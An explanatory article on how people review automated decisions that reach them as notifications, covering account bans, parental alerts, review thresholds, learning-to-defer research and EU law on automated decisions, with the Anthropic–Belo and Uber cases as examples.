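# Human review of automated decisions that reach people as notifications

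## From automated analysis to a message: the steps and the people involved

Banks, insurers, employers, public agencies, social networks and AI companies use software to analyse what people do and decide, for example, whether to refuse a loan, close an account, remove a post or alert a parent. People usually learn of the result from an email, a text message, a push notification or a letter. An employee may check the case before the message goes out, after the person objects, both times or never. Such a check is called human review when the person doing it has the power to change the result.

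### The Belo case

In April 2026 Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, closed the accounts of Belo, an Argentine financial technology firm. More than 60 people lost access to Claude, along with their saved conversations and the connections they had set up between Claude and their other software. Belo's chief technology officer, Pato Molina, posted a screenshot of the email announcing the ban. NDTV's *Anthropic's Claude Shut Down Firm Without Explanation, Claims CTO And Issues Warning* quotes the email. Anthropic wrote that its automated systems had detected "a high volume of signals" that violated its usage policy, that its team had reviewed the signals to validate the finding, and that it had therefore revoked access. The email linked to an appeal form.

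The email didn't specify a rule. Molina wrote that he hadn't "the faintest idea" which policy the firm had breached, according to Business Today's *Never put all your eggs in one basket* (2026). He complained publicly on X, and after about 15 hours the accounts worked again. Molina's explanation was "a false positive", meaning that the software had flagged a customer who had done nothing wrong. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic nuked a company's access to Claude* (2026) leaves open whether Anthropic restored the accounts unprompted or because of the bad publicity.

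Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes how the company generally decides on bans. Specially tuned versions of Claude act as classifiers, programs that sort material into categories, and each checks ongoing conversations for a particular kind of violation. The company also investigates patterns of violations. It may then warn the user or, in severe cases, close the account.

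### The steps

A loan application or an insurance claim can follow much the same route as Belo's accounts. The full route has nine steps, though many cases skip some of them.

1. Data. The *operator*, which is the company or agency that runs the system and answers for its decisions, collects material about someone: payments, posts, chat messages, an application form. That someone is the *affected person*, the person whom the decision is about.
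2. Score. Software analyses the material and produces a score, often a percentage, for how likely it is that the person will default, say, or has broken a rule. Some tools produce only a yes or a no, as when a program compares an uploaded image with a database of known illegal ones. The software need not involve AI: the EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a paper by the European Data Protection Supervisor, also covers systems that apply fixed rules.
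3. Threshold. The operator draws a line, and a case that crosses it gets a *flag*, the software's mark that the case needs action or review. Anthropic, for instance, ties its warnings to customers who plug Claude into their own software to thresholds for violations across the customer's whole account.
4. *Review before sending*, which is optional. A person checks the flagged case before the message goes out or the decision takes effect. In the process that OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) sets out for ChatGPT, trained reviewers read the flagged material together with the surrounding conversation. They can find a violation, pass the case on for closer study or dismiss it.
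5. *Notice*. The operator sends a message that tells the *recipient* of the decision. The recipient is usually the affected person, but it can be a parent, a contact whom the person chose in advance, or the police.
6. Response. The recipient accepts the decision, ignores the message, answers it or appeals. OpenAI puts an appeal link in the email that announces a closed account, and asks for the account's identification numbers and any relevant context. Anthropic has banned users log in with the banned account to reach its form.
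7. *Review on appeal*, also optional. A person checks the case after the notice, because the affected person objects.
8. Remedy. If the objection succeeds, the operator reopens the account, pays the claim or puts the post back.
9. Correction of the system. The operator changes the data, the scoring or the threshold so that the same mistake does not happen to the next person.

An *automated decision* is an outcome that software reaches for a particular person by analysing data, such as a ban, a refusal or an alert. A ban that the software proposed and an employee then confirmed still counts. The law often uses a narrower category, "solely automated" decisions, which excludes any in which a person played a meaningful part.

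The last two steps, giving the affected person a remedy and correcting the system, are easy to confuse. Belo got its accounts back, but none of the press reports mentions a change to Anthropic's detection software. Without one, a similar firm could set off the same flag a week later. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026), a self-assessment tool for EU institutions, calls for both an appeal route that people can easily use and a way to use their responses when retraining or updating the system. In its draft guidance *What are the ADM safeguards?*, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, says that the system itself may need repair if reviewers regularly change decisions when people challenge them.

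In both kinds of review, the reviewers have already seen the machine's answer, or at least know that it flagged the case. *Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output despite having grounds to reject it. A reviewer shows this bias when they read a harmless conversation labelled "probable violation" and confirm the violation because of the label. The EDPS adds that a system can steer people by deciding which options they see.

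Two ratios describe the appeal stage. The *appeal rate* is the number of appeals divided by the number of decisions. The *overturn rate* is the number of decisions the operator reverses on appeal divided by the number of appeals. If an operator bans 1,000 accounts, 50 owners appeal and 10 get their accounts back, the appeal rate is 5 percent and the overturn rate is 20 percent, but the operator has reversed only 1 percent of its bans. Anthropic's *Platform Security* lists the three counts used to calculate these rates: banned accounts, appeals and overturned appeals.

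### In the loop and on the loop

Operators often promise "a human in the loop". *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) traces the phrase to three fields. In aviation the human was there to prevent unintended harm, and in the debate over autonomous weapons to authorise grave actions. In machine learning the human's responses also served to train the model further. A customer therefore can't learn much from the phrase alone. Someone who labels old cases to improve future software is "in the loop" in the machine-learning sense, but has no say over the emails being sent now.

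*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) gives a cleaner definition, based on what happens if the human does nothing. With a *human in the loop*, which the paper calls a gate, nothing takes effect until that person acts. With a *human on the loop*, which it calls a switch, the system runs to its conclusion by default while a person watches and can stop or change the result.

A clerk who reviews an insurance company's refusal letters is "in the loop" if each letter waits until the clerk clicks "approve", and "on the loop" if every letter goes out at five o'clock unless the clerk stops it. The clerk's screen might look nearly identical in both cases, and on an ordinary day the same letters might go out. But when the clerk is ill, the company sends no refusals in the first case and all of them in the second.

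This definition considers a person's place in the process but not the quality of their review. A clerk who must approve every letter is still in the loop even if they approve them all unread, because no letter can go out without their click. Baum and Laux call this rubber-stamping and do not count it as oversight. They require someone who is prepared to monitor the system and in a position to intervene, so as to reduce the risks substantially.

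People on the loop also differ in when they can act. A supervisor with a live dashboard can stop a decision before it takes effect, while an auditor reading last week's log can only change how the system treats future cases, because last week's letters have already arrived. The EDPS warns that when people check only a sample of decisions afterwards, the harm may already have happened and errors outside the sample may go unnoticed. Baum and Laux also include an arrangement in which people set limits before the system runs and revise them based on what it does. For example, an operator might bar its software from closing any business account by itself. One item on the EDPS checklist is whether supervisors have "stop-the-line" authority, the power to halt the whole system when they suspect a general fault.

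Sources differ on whether the people who review appeals are part of the loop. Verfassungsblog (2025), a forum for legal scholarship, includes the staff who handle complaints about removed posts in the content moderation loop, though only after the event. By Baum and Laux's definition, these staff are not in the loop for the removal, because the post came down without them. They are hardly on the loop either, since they do not watch the system and act only when somebody complains. The ICO uses the terms "human involvement" and "human intervention" instead of the loop metaphor. Human involvement is the part people play while the operator is making the decision, and human intervention is the review an affected person can ask for afterwards. Spot checks are not human intervention in this sense, because the affected person does not initiate them.

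### Five cases compared

Arrangements vary from one operator to the next. The table gives a common one for each case.

| Case | Operator | Affected person | Recipient | Where the human stands | Possible harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit refusal | Lender | Applicant | Applicant | Often outside the loop; reviews the refusal if the applicant asks | The applicant goes without a loan because of wrong or old data |
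| Account ban | AI company or other online service | Account holder | Account holder | In the loop if staff must confirm the flag; otherwise only on appeal | The account holder loses working tools, files and past conversations |
| Alert to a parent | AI company | Teenager | Parent | In the loop for some alerts, which a reviewer must check before sending | A false alarm damages trust at home; a missed case leaves the teenager without help |
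| Removed post | Online platform | Author | Author | Often outside the loop; reviews the removal if the author complains | Lawful speech disappears, and with it an audience or income |
| Bank's fraud text | Bank | Customer | Customer | Often no bank employee at first; the customer checks the payment | The bank blocks a genuine payment, or a fraudulent one goes through |

An outsider can find it hard to tell what role a human plays in a given decision. OpenAI's account of how it deals with possible violence describes trained staff assessing accounts and conversations after a flag. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation*, which covers enforcement more broadly, says only that its team "may" review flagged content. The human role can also vary within a single feature. According to OpenAI's *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT*, trained reviewers evaluate serious concerns about self-harm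 and disordered eating before a parent is notified by email, text or push notification, while alerts about violence may follow a different process. A parent could receive both kinds of alert without knowing that they had gone through different processes.

In the fraud case, the recipient does the review that an employee does in other cases. A customer who answers "yes, that was me" may be the first person to consider whether the software's decision was correct.

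The alert to a parent also differs from the other cases because the message is itself the decision. After a successful objection, a bank can release a payment and a platform can restore a post, but an alert that a child may be in danger can't be taken back once the parent has read it. A human check can prevent a false alarm only if it happens before the alert is sent.

### Notice, reasons and the power to change a decision

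Notice of a decision, reasons for it and a way to change it are separate things. Belo was notified straight away but was given little explanation, since "usage policy" covers many rules, and its official means of changing the decision was a form. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* makes a separate commitment on each point. The company "may" notify the user with details and reasons, "may" reassess the case on appeal, and "will" reverse the action if the appeal succeeds.

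Any of the three can occur without the others. A fraud text may not explain why the payment looked suspicious, even though a one-word reply releases the money. A lender could give two pages of reasons but no way to reopen the case. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Contestability*, guidance for Australian government bodies, covers notification and challenge under separate headings. Under the guidance, the notice should state that an AI system materially influenced the action and explain how to challenge it. The agency should then provide a timely opportunity to do so, however clear the notice is.

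People who know the reasons for a decision know what to dispute in an appeal. In the ICO's example of an automated loan decision, the applicant might need to know what data the lender used, what period it covered and which risk factors the system identified. An applicant who learns that the lender counted a debt they paid off last year can send the receipt, but they would have to guess at the problem if told only that they "did not meet our criteria". EU law requires an online service that restricts a user's content or account to give an explanation, called a *statement of reasons*.

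The ICO distinguishes between three requests a person can make about an automated decision. They can ask to contest the outcome, to have a human review the case, or to give their point of view, which includes supplying information the operator missed. An operator might accept a customer's documents and never show them to anyone, or show them to an employee without the authority to reverse the decision. The ICO's guidance says the reviewer should consider the new evidence along with the original data and should have the authority to change the decision. People who complain will seldom make these distinctions, and the ICO expects that a single challenge may amount to all three requests.

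## How software decides which cases to flag and which to send to a person

Suppose a bank's software gives an account a score of 0.2, meaning a 20 percent chance that the account holder is committing fraud. The bank could freeze the account, leave it alone or ask an employee to look. To choose, the bank has to consider both the score and how much harm each kind of mistake would do.

### Where to draw the line

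The bank can act on a false alarm, or false positive, as Anthropic did with Belo by Molina's account. Or it can leave a real case alone, which is a *miss*, or false negative. Call the cost of a false alarm c_FP, the cost of a miss c_FN, and the probability that the case is real p. Acting is a mistake only when the case isn't real, so it costs (1 − p) · c_FP on average. Doing nothing costs p · c_FN on average. Acting is therefore the cheaper choice when

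p · c_FN > (1 − p) · c_FP,

and solving for p gives the threshold:

p > c_FP / (c_FP + c_FN).

The usual source for this rule is Elkan's *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (2001). If a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, the threshold is 0.5. If a miss is nine times as bad (c_FP = 1, c_FN = 9), the threshold drops to 0.1, and the bank freezes the account that scored 0.2 even though four out of five such customers are honest. If a false alarm is nine times as bad, the threshold is 0.9.

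The documentation for scikit-learn, a free machine-learning library, applies the rule to credit. Refusing a good borrower costs 1 and accepting a bad one costs 5. The documentation mistakenly gives the threshold as 1/5, which is the ratio of the two costs, while the formula gives 1/6. The documentation's two conditions matter more than this error. The data must be representative and plentiful, and the model must be *calibrated*, meaning that about 20 percent of the cases that score 0.2 turn out to be real. Without calibration, the scores only rank cases, and the operator has to find a workable threshold by trying several on past cases.

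Operators rarely publish how they weigh misses against false alarms when they set a threshold. Meta's *New Alerts to Let Parents Know if Their Teen May Need Support* (2026) comes fairly close. It introduces alerts that Meta sends to parents who supervise a teenager's Instagram account when the teenager repeatedly searches for terms related to suicide or self-harm. The threshold is "a few searches within a short period of time". Meta says it erred on the side of caution and accepts that some parents will get an alert without real cause for concern, so it treats a miss as far worse than a false alarm. But it also says that needless alerts make all the alerts less useful, which is a reason not to set the threshold too low. A parent who has had three false alarms may ignore the fourth alert, so the harm of a false alarm includes part of the harm of a later miss.

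### Which cases are worth a reviewer's time

The third option is to ask an employee to review the case. If we assume for now that the reviewer is always right, the only loss from a review is the time it takes, r. Without a reviewer, the operator would choose between acting, with an expected loss of (1 − p) · c_FP, and doing nothing, with an expected loss of p · c_FN. A review is worthwhile when both of these losses are greater than r, which happens when p lies between r / c_FN and 1 − r / c_FP.

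With c_FP = 1, c_FN = 9 and r = 0.3, the band runs from about 0.03 to 0.7. The table shows the calculation for five scores.

| Probability that the case is real | Cost of doing nothing | Cost of acting | Cost of review | Cheapest choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.98 | 0.30 | Do nothing |
| 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.95 | 0.30 | Review |
| 0.20 | 1.80 | 0.80 | 0.30 | Review |
| 0.60 | 5.40 | 0.40 | 0.30 | Review |
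| 0.80 | 7.20 | 0.20 | 0.30 | Act without review |

Review saves the most at the threshold, 0.1, rather than at 0.5, where the software is least sure. At the threshold, either automatic choice has an expected cost of 0.9. If a review cost more than that, the review band would disappear and the operator would have no reason, on these costs, to employ reviewers.

At a score just above 0.7, the bank freezes the account with no human check, even though nearly three in ten of those customers are honest. This happens because the bank sets the cost of a wrongly frozen account at 1, only about three times the cost of a review. If it set that cost at 10, to reflect a customer who can't pay the rent, the review band would extend up to 0.97. The operator chooses these numbers, so the customer's losses count only as far as the operator includes them.

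Meta's *How We Review Content* (2020) describes a design of this kind for posts. The software may remove a post by itself when it rates a violation as nearly certain, and it queues less certain cases for human teams. Reviewers also make mistakes, so a review is worth less than the formula suggests, and the range of cases worth sending to a person is narrower.

### Why most flags for rare events are wrong

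Software that looks for something rare can produce mostly false alarms even if it is very accurate. Suppose 1,000 of a service's 10 million users are planning violence, and the software detects 90 percent of them and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of everyone else. It will correctly flag 900 people and wrongly flag about 10,000.

The software flags 900 of the 1,000 real cases and misses 100. It also flags 0.1 percent of the other 9,999,000 users, which is 9,999 people. About 8 percent of the 10,899 flags are right. Reviewing all of them at five minutes each takes about 908 hours, a full working week for 23 people. If the software produced that many flags every day, the operator would need more than 110 reviewers on eight-hour shifts.

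At the costs given in the table, acting on every flag would cost the operator 9,999, or 1 for each of 9,999 false alarms. Ignoring every flag would cost less, at 8,100, or 9 for each of 900 misses. Having people review every flag would cost only about 3,270, which is the reason for using reviewers.

A test can hide the problem if its sample contains too many real cases. When half the cases are real, about 99.9 percent of the same software's flags will be right. Only the share of real cases, which statisticians call the *base rate*, has changed. This is why scikit-learn's condition about representative data matters, and why readers can't tell much about a particular flag from a claim of "99.9 percent accuracy" unless they also know how rare real cases are.

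Cutting the false alarm rate tenfold, to 0.01 percent, would still leave more than half the flags wrong, even if the software still caught 90 percent of real cases. It would usually catch fewer, because a stricter threshold also excludes more real cases.

### When there are more flags than reviewers can read

Suppose the operator has five reviewers and not 23. In a week they can read 2,400 of the 10,899 flags.

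The simplest response is to raise the threshold. If this cuts the false alarm rate to 0.01 percent and the detection rate to 60 percent, the software produces about 1,600 flags, which the five reviewers can manage in 133 hours of work. But the number of missed cases rises from 100 to 400. The 300 extra misses affect the people the system was supposed to protect, such as victims of violence or fraud, or a teenager whose parent is not notified. They are unlikely to learn that a different setting would have caught their case.

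Meta raised its thresholds in early 2025 to reduce mistakes, not to save reviewers' time. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025), the company was removing millions of items a day in December 2024, and one or two of every ten removals may have been mistakes. This estimate excludes its action against large-scale spam. Meta then switched off some faulty detectors, improved others, required more confidence before a removal and sometimes added layers of review. It reports that mistakes in the United States fell by half. Over the same period, the prevalence of violent and graphic content on Facebook rose from 0.06–0.07 percent to about 0.09 percent, which Meta attributes partly to users sharing more of it and partly to the effort to make fewer mistakes.

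An operator can also keep every flag and rank the queue. Meta ranks posts for human review by how severe the possible harm is, how fast the post is spreading and how likely it is to break the rules. Its reviewers previously spent the vast majority of their time on users' reports, many of them about trivial or harmless posts, so ranking puts their time to better use. Ranking errors hurt the people affected by cases at the bottom of the queue. If nothing takes effect until a reviewer acts, these are the people harmed by real violations that were ranked low. If the software has already removed the post or frozen the account, they are wrongly flagged people with small audiences and minor cases, who may never get a review.

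The ranking can also favour prominent people. Meta's *Reviewing high-impact content accurately via our cross-check system* describes an extra queue for flagged posts by users on special lists, which included journalists, human rights organisations and significant business partners. From 2020 Meta ranked most of that queue by the risk of a wrongful removal, and one factor was how sensitive the user was. Two people could therefore publish the same sentence and have different chances of a second review, though there is a case for this, since wrongly silencing a news outlet affects all its readers.

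Sampling takes even less reviewer time. If the reviewers read 500 random flags, which takes about 42 hours, they will find around 41 real cases, and the operator can estimate that between 6 and 11 percent of all its flags are correct. That is enough to show that the threshold needs work, but the other 10,399 flags go unreviewed, so any errors the default produces still affect the people flagged.

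Meta's *precision metric* explains that the company measures precision, the share of its enforcement actions that were correct, by reviewing samples of the content it acted on and labeling each item as a real violation or not. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) gives a precision of around 91 percent for Facebook and 92 percent for Instagram at the end of June 2026, so roughly one action in eleven or twelve was wrong. These percentages describe completed actions, so they aren't comparable to the 8 percent in the example, which describes flags before anyone has reviewed them. Meta's *False Positive Volume* points out that if the company acts on more content at the same precision, it wrongly affects more people.

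The remaining option is to let the software decide alone, at either end of the band. By early 2025 Meta was using large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, to take posts out of the review queue when they were very probably harmless. A mistake there leaves people exposed to a harmful post. *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) describes Meta's plan for "AI-first enforcement" wherever the new systems consistently beat the existing ones in tests. Mistakes in enforcement affect people whose posts or accounts are wrongly flagged, and their main protection is an appeal. Meta keeps people in charge of the most consequential decisions, including reports to the police and final decisions on appeals against disabled accounts.

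*Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (heise online, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that language models had already replaced half of all requests for human review at Meta, and that the company planned to have AI handle nine in ten moderation tasks for some types of content by the end of 2026. Meta says that its AI systems make 13 percent fewer mistakes than people on average and find 10 percent more violations. But some employees told the Guardian about "skeleton teams", software that misreads nuance, particularly in languages other than English, and wrongful removals that have become harder to fix, according to *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026). Meta rejects the criticism.

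Both accounts could be true. Results can improve on average while getting worse in a language that makes up a small part of the test. And if the error rate falls by 13 percent while removals rise by 20 percent, the number of mistakes rises by about 4 percent.

### Counting the queue as a cost

A fixed review cost of 0.3 leaves out the delay that each review causes for the cases behind it. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) includes this delay in the decision. In its setup, a language model answers a stream of questions, and an operator can send any of them to human experts with limited time. The best policy is to send a question to the experts only if the expected cost of a wrong answer exceeds the combined cost of the review and the extra waiting it causes. This waiting can grow quickly. If the experts handle one case at a time, clearing a queue of 20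 involves nearly four times as much total waiting as clearing a queue of 10.

For the bank, this means the review band shrinks as the backlog grows. If waiting adds 0.4 to the review cost of 0.3, the band narrows from 0.03–0.7 to about 0.08–0.3. A customer who scores 0.5 then gets an automatic freeze instead of the human review they would have had with a shorter backlog. This may be the efficient policy, but it would be hard to justify to the customer.

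Saketos and colleagues also address the problem that the operator finds out whether the software was right only in the cases that a person checked. If early results happen to make the software look more reliable than it is at a certain confidence level, the operator stops sending those cases to people and never collects the evidence that would correct the impression. Their algorithm therefore starts with a lower estimate of the software's accuracy than the evidence so far suggests, and sends more cases to people until it has enough results. They tested it on mathematical and medical questions. Like the simple band, their model assumes that the experts are always right.

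### Learning to defer

*Learning to defer* is a method of training a model to hand over the cases that a person is more likely than the model to judge correctly. The model's confidence isn't enough to identify these cases, because a person may find a low-confidence case just as hard. For example, a blurred photograph may be unclear to both the software and the reviewer, while a post full of local slang may be hard for the software but easy for someone who grew up with it.

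The developer needs past cases with both the correct answer and the human reviewer's answer. The model learns to produce the usual labels, such as "hate speech" or "harmless", and one extra output, "defer". Training rewards the defer output only on cases that the reviewer got right. Ideally, the model then defers whenever the reviewer is at least as likely to be correct as it is. If the software has a 70 percent chance of being right about the slang and the reviewer is right about such posts 95 percent of the time, the post goes to the reviewer. If the software has a 60 percent chance of being right about the photograph and the reviewer is right 55 percent of the time, the software keeps it. The basic version no longer assumes a perfect reviewer, but it doesn't account for the reviewer's time.

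It also treats the reviewer as constant. According to *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints* (2026), most of this research pairs one model with one person and learns the rule once, from old records. But people get tired, and their accuracy can fall within hours. In *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026) cite a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, whose specificity (the share of healthy cases they correctly cleared) was about 83 percent in the early morning and 72 percent in the late morning. Mou and colleagues also found a decline in an easy task, naming the object in a small picture. Nine paid annotators who had passed the attention checks became less accurate by more than ten percentage points between the first and second halves of a session.

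In their own study, the researchers tested whether a model can adjust to this by comparing two versions with a standard model that ignores time. One version learns a separate deferral rule for each position in a work session. The other keeps a running memory of the session and of whether the reviewer's recent answers were correct.

The hate speech test used 24,783 tweets in blocks of ten, with simulated reviewers whose accuracy declined steadily, rose and then fell, or improved with practice. For the steadily declining reviewer, the version with a memory raised the combined accuracy of software and reviewer from 90.7 to 92.1 percent, which removes about one error in seven. The gain was 1.3 points for the reviewer whose accuracy rose and then fell, and 0.9 for the one who improved. The accuracy curves were stylised and not based on any real moderator, and nobody tires this way over ten tweets.

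The picture-naming experiment is closer to real behaviour. The researchers modelled three reviewers on real annotators' accuracy over time, and the version with a memory gained 3.3, 2.2 and 0.9 points. When they replayed the 200 answers each annotator had given, the gains were 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 points, the last too small to distinguish from chance. For chest X-rays, they simulated a radiologist who tired over the working week. The system's score for separating scans with a condition from scans without it rose from 0.79 to 0.84, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. They had exaggerated the fatigue to make differences between the methods visible, so the result shows that the method works in principle but probably overstates the benefit in a hospital.

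Surprisingly little of the gain in the picture task came from tracking the reviewer's performance. Without feedback on correctness, the system lost at most 0.36 points, because it had already learned in training when each reviewer tended to make mistakes. Feedback mattered more when a reviewer departed from the usual pattern.

Deferring cases to a reviewer can itself cause fatigue. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) models how each case the software hands over adds to the reviewer's workload and so changes their accuracy on later cases. A good policy therefore has to save the reviewer for the cases that need them most. The paper tested its method on a standard set of pictures, averaging accuracy over every possible division of work between person and machine. When reviewers tired rapidly, the method scored 72.4, against 67.4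 for the best rival. When they stayed sharp, the scores were 79.6 and 78.8. These reviewers were also simulated, and every case tired them equally, whereas a real moderator may find one video more exhausting than fifty spam posts.

Reviewers vary in availability as well as skill. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) tests systems in which reviewers come and go and their accuracy drifts. In the hardest setting, it drifts between perfect and random. A rule learned from last year's team may therefore not suit this year's team or the night shift.

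A system that adapts to fatigue is more likely to decide an affected person's case alone when reviewers are tired. Mou and colleagues warn that this reduces human oversight if the software is wrong, and they want reviewers to remain able to override it. They also note that a system that rarely defers can't detect when a reviewer has recovered, because it measures the reviewer's performance only on the cases it hands over. Occasionally sending a reviewer a case to check for recovery would help, but it would also require the operator to keep a running record of each employee's mistakes. Mou and colleagues say the operator should use this record only for assigning cases and never for monitoring staff.

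## When the law requires a human decision

Whether a person looks at a flagged case depends partly on cost, but for some decisions the law requires it. A bank that would rather freeze accounts automatically may therefore not be free to do so. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining automated decision-making*, traces the idea to a French law of 1978, which barred courts from basing a judgment of someone's behaviour solely on automated processing. An EU directive extended the principle to other decisions in 1995. The current rule is Article 22 of the EU's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), or GDPR, which has applied since May 2018.

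### Article 22 of the GDPR

Article 22 gives people "the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects for them or "similarly significantly affects" them. The regulation calls the affected person the data subject and the operator the controller.

The rule applies only if three conditions are met. There must be a decision, it must rest solely on automated processing, and it must have a legal or similarly serious effect. Automated processing includes *profiling*, the use of personal data to evaluate or predict something about a person, such as their reliability or performance at work. Rijo gives cancelling a contract and refusing a social benefit as examples of legal effects. The regulation's preamble gives two other examples of decisions that count, the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment without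 human intervention.

The third condition excludes many automated decisions. A text about suspected fraud that the customer clears up in a minute would be unlikely to qualify, while a frozen account that leaves someone unable to pay the rent probably would. A ban from an AI service is harder to classify, because its effect may range from a nuisance to the loss of a livelihood, depending on the user. Belo itself could not rely on Article 22 in any case, because the GDPR protects people, not companies.

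An operator may still lawfully let software make a decision that meets all three conditions if this is necessary for entering into or carrying out a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it and lays down suitable safeguards, or if the person has explicitly consented. For decisions based on especially sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity, the operator also needs explicit consent or a substantial public interest.

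An operator that relies on a contract or on consent must at least offer "human intervention on the part of the controller", let the person express their point of view, and let them contest the decision. If the operator relies on a national law instead, that law must provide for the same three safeguards, as the CJEU (2023), the EU's highest court, held in a case about credit scores.

A lender can therefore comply in two ways. It can have an employee decide each application, in which case Article 22 doesn't apply, or it can let the software decide under one of the exceptions and have an employee review the refusal if the applicant objects. Oddly, this means Article 22 gives a right to human review to applicants refused by the software but not to those refused by an employee who read the file, even if the employee got it wrong.

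The Article 29 Working Party's *Guidelines on Automated individual decision-making and Profiling* (2017), which the EU's data protection authorities drew up together, treat Article 22 as a ban, even though its text uses the word "right". The CJEU agreed, calling Article 22 a "prohibition in principle" that nobody needs to invoke individually. If it were only a right to object, a lender could automate every refusal and wait for complaints.

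### When a human check counts

Under the Article 29 Working Party's guidelines, an operator cannot avoid Article 22 by paying someone to click "approve" on every decision. *Article 29 Working Party Releases Guidelines on Automated Individual Decision-Making and Profiling*, a summary by the law firm Hunton Andrews Kurth, explains that a "token gesture" is not enough. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should assess all the relevant data, including anything the affected person has added.

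The Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), published a more detailed draft, *Consultation Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025). According to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026), the draft requires reviewers to be able to overrule the software and to do so when the case calls for it. The AP published its final guidance in July 2025. Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention* (2025) adds that reviewers must consider all relevant factors, including those the algorithm left out. A clerk who sees only a score and an "approve" button can't do this because they have nothing to compare the score with.

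A Dutch appeal court applied the standard to the ride-hailing company Uber in April 2023. Uber had told several drivers it was closing their accounts for fraud, and they wanted to know what data the decisions were based on. Uber replied that a risk team in Kraków had investigated each case by hand after the software flagged possible fraud. WageIndicator's *April 2023*, a summary of the case, reports the court's view that Uber had not shown these checks to be much more than "a purely symbolic act". Nobody had spoken to the drivers, and the court had no examples of the risk team contacting a driver after a temporary block and using the conversation to decide whether to make it permanent.

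The court ordered Uber to give the drivers information about the decisions. In October 2023 a court found that Uber had not complied and ordered it to pay €584,000, plus €4,000 for each further day, according to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023).

Uber lost the point because it couldn't show what its staff in Kraków did, though they may well have been diligent. An operator that relies on human review therefore needs a record of it. A high rate of agreement with the software doesn't show whether the review was genuine, because an honest reviewer will confirm nearly every flag if the software flags only clear cases. The time spent is often better evidence, since someone who confirms 600 refusals in an hour has an average of six seconds for each.

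### Credit scores and the SCHUFA judgment

Many lenders buy credit scores from another company, which makes it less clear who made the decision. The CJEU dealt with this in December 2023 in case C-634/21, which concerned SCHUFA, a private German company that supplies information on people's creditworthiness.

A lender turned down a woman, identified in the judgment as OQ, after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA for the data it held on her and told it to erase entries that she said were wrong. SCHUFA disclosed her score and outlined its method in broad terms, but refused to reveal which factors it had used and how it had weighted them, claiming these were trade secrets. It also argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions. The regional data protection authority sided with SCHUFA. OQ went to the administrative court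 in Wiesbaden, which referred the question to the CJEU.

Under SCHUFA's argument, OQ could not have required anyone to explain the score. The lender, which had made the decision, did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score, and SCHUFA would have had no duty to explain an automated decision it had not made. The CJEU ruled instead that the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The Wiesbaden court had found that banks refused loan applications from consumers with poor scores in almost all cases.

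Under the judgment, an agency can still produce credit scores if one of the three exceptions applies. The CJEU left the Wiesbaden court to decide whether Germany's law on scoring provides one, while noting that court's serious doubts. The CJEU also did not define how heavily a lender must rely on a score to draw on it "strongly". A bank that refuses 98 of every 100 applicants with low scores is probably covered. If it refuses 60 after looking at their income and savings, the score may be only one factor among several.

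The same reasoning could apply within a single company, though the CJEU did not extend it that far. If a moderator follows the software's label in almost every case, the label is arguably the decision and the moderator's review is a formality. The court was concerned with a three-party arrangement in which two companies could have avoided the rule by splitting the work between them.

In a later case, C-203/22, the CJEU also limited the use of trade secrets as a reason to withhold information. Rijo reports that since February 2025, an operator that wants to withhold trade secrets has to submit its claim to the data protection authority or a court.

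### The Uber fine

In 2020 the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a French human rights organisation, complained about Uber to the CNIL, France's data protection authority, on behalf of 171 drivers. Among other issues, the complaint covered accounts that Uber had closed automatically. The case went to the AP, the Dutch data protection authority, because Uber has its European headquarters in the Netherlands. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026) lists two earlier fines from the same proceedings: €10 million in December 2023 for failing to inform drivers, and €290 million in July 2024 for transferring their data out of the EU. In August 2026 the AP fined Uber a further €824,990,000, mainly for the automated decisions. Sterling's *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* ranks this as the second-largest fine under the GDPR, after the €1.2 billion that Ireland imposed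 on Meta in 2023.

The decision concerns events between 2018 and 2022. Uber's software monitored how people drove and how customers rated them. It suspended accounts when it detected possible fraud, such as taking an unnecessary detour or accepting trips without intending to complete them. It also suspended drivers with low ratings and, according to the AP, permanently removed some whose ratings stayed low. The CNIL describes a "complete absence of human intervention" in these decisions. Drivers could not earn through Uber without their accounts, so the AP found that the decisions affected them significantly. Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026) quotes a statement by the AP's deputy chair, Monique Verdier, that "these decisions should first have been reviewed by a human."

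The AP also found that Uber had not told drivers enough about its automated decisions. This made the first violation worse, because a driver who assumes an employee has studied the case has no reason to ask for human review.

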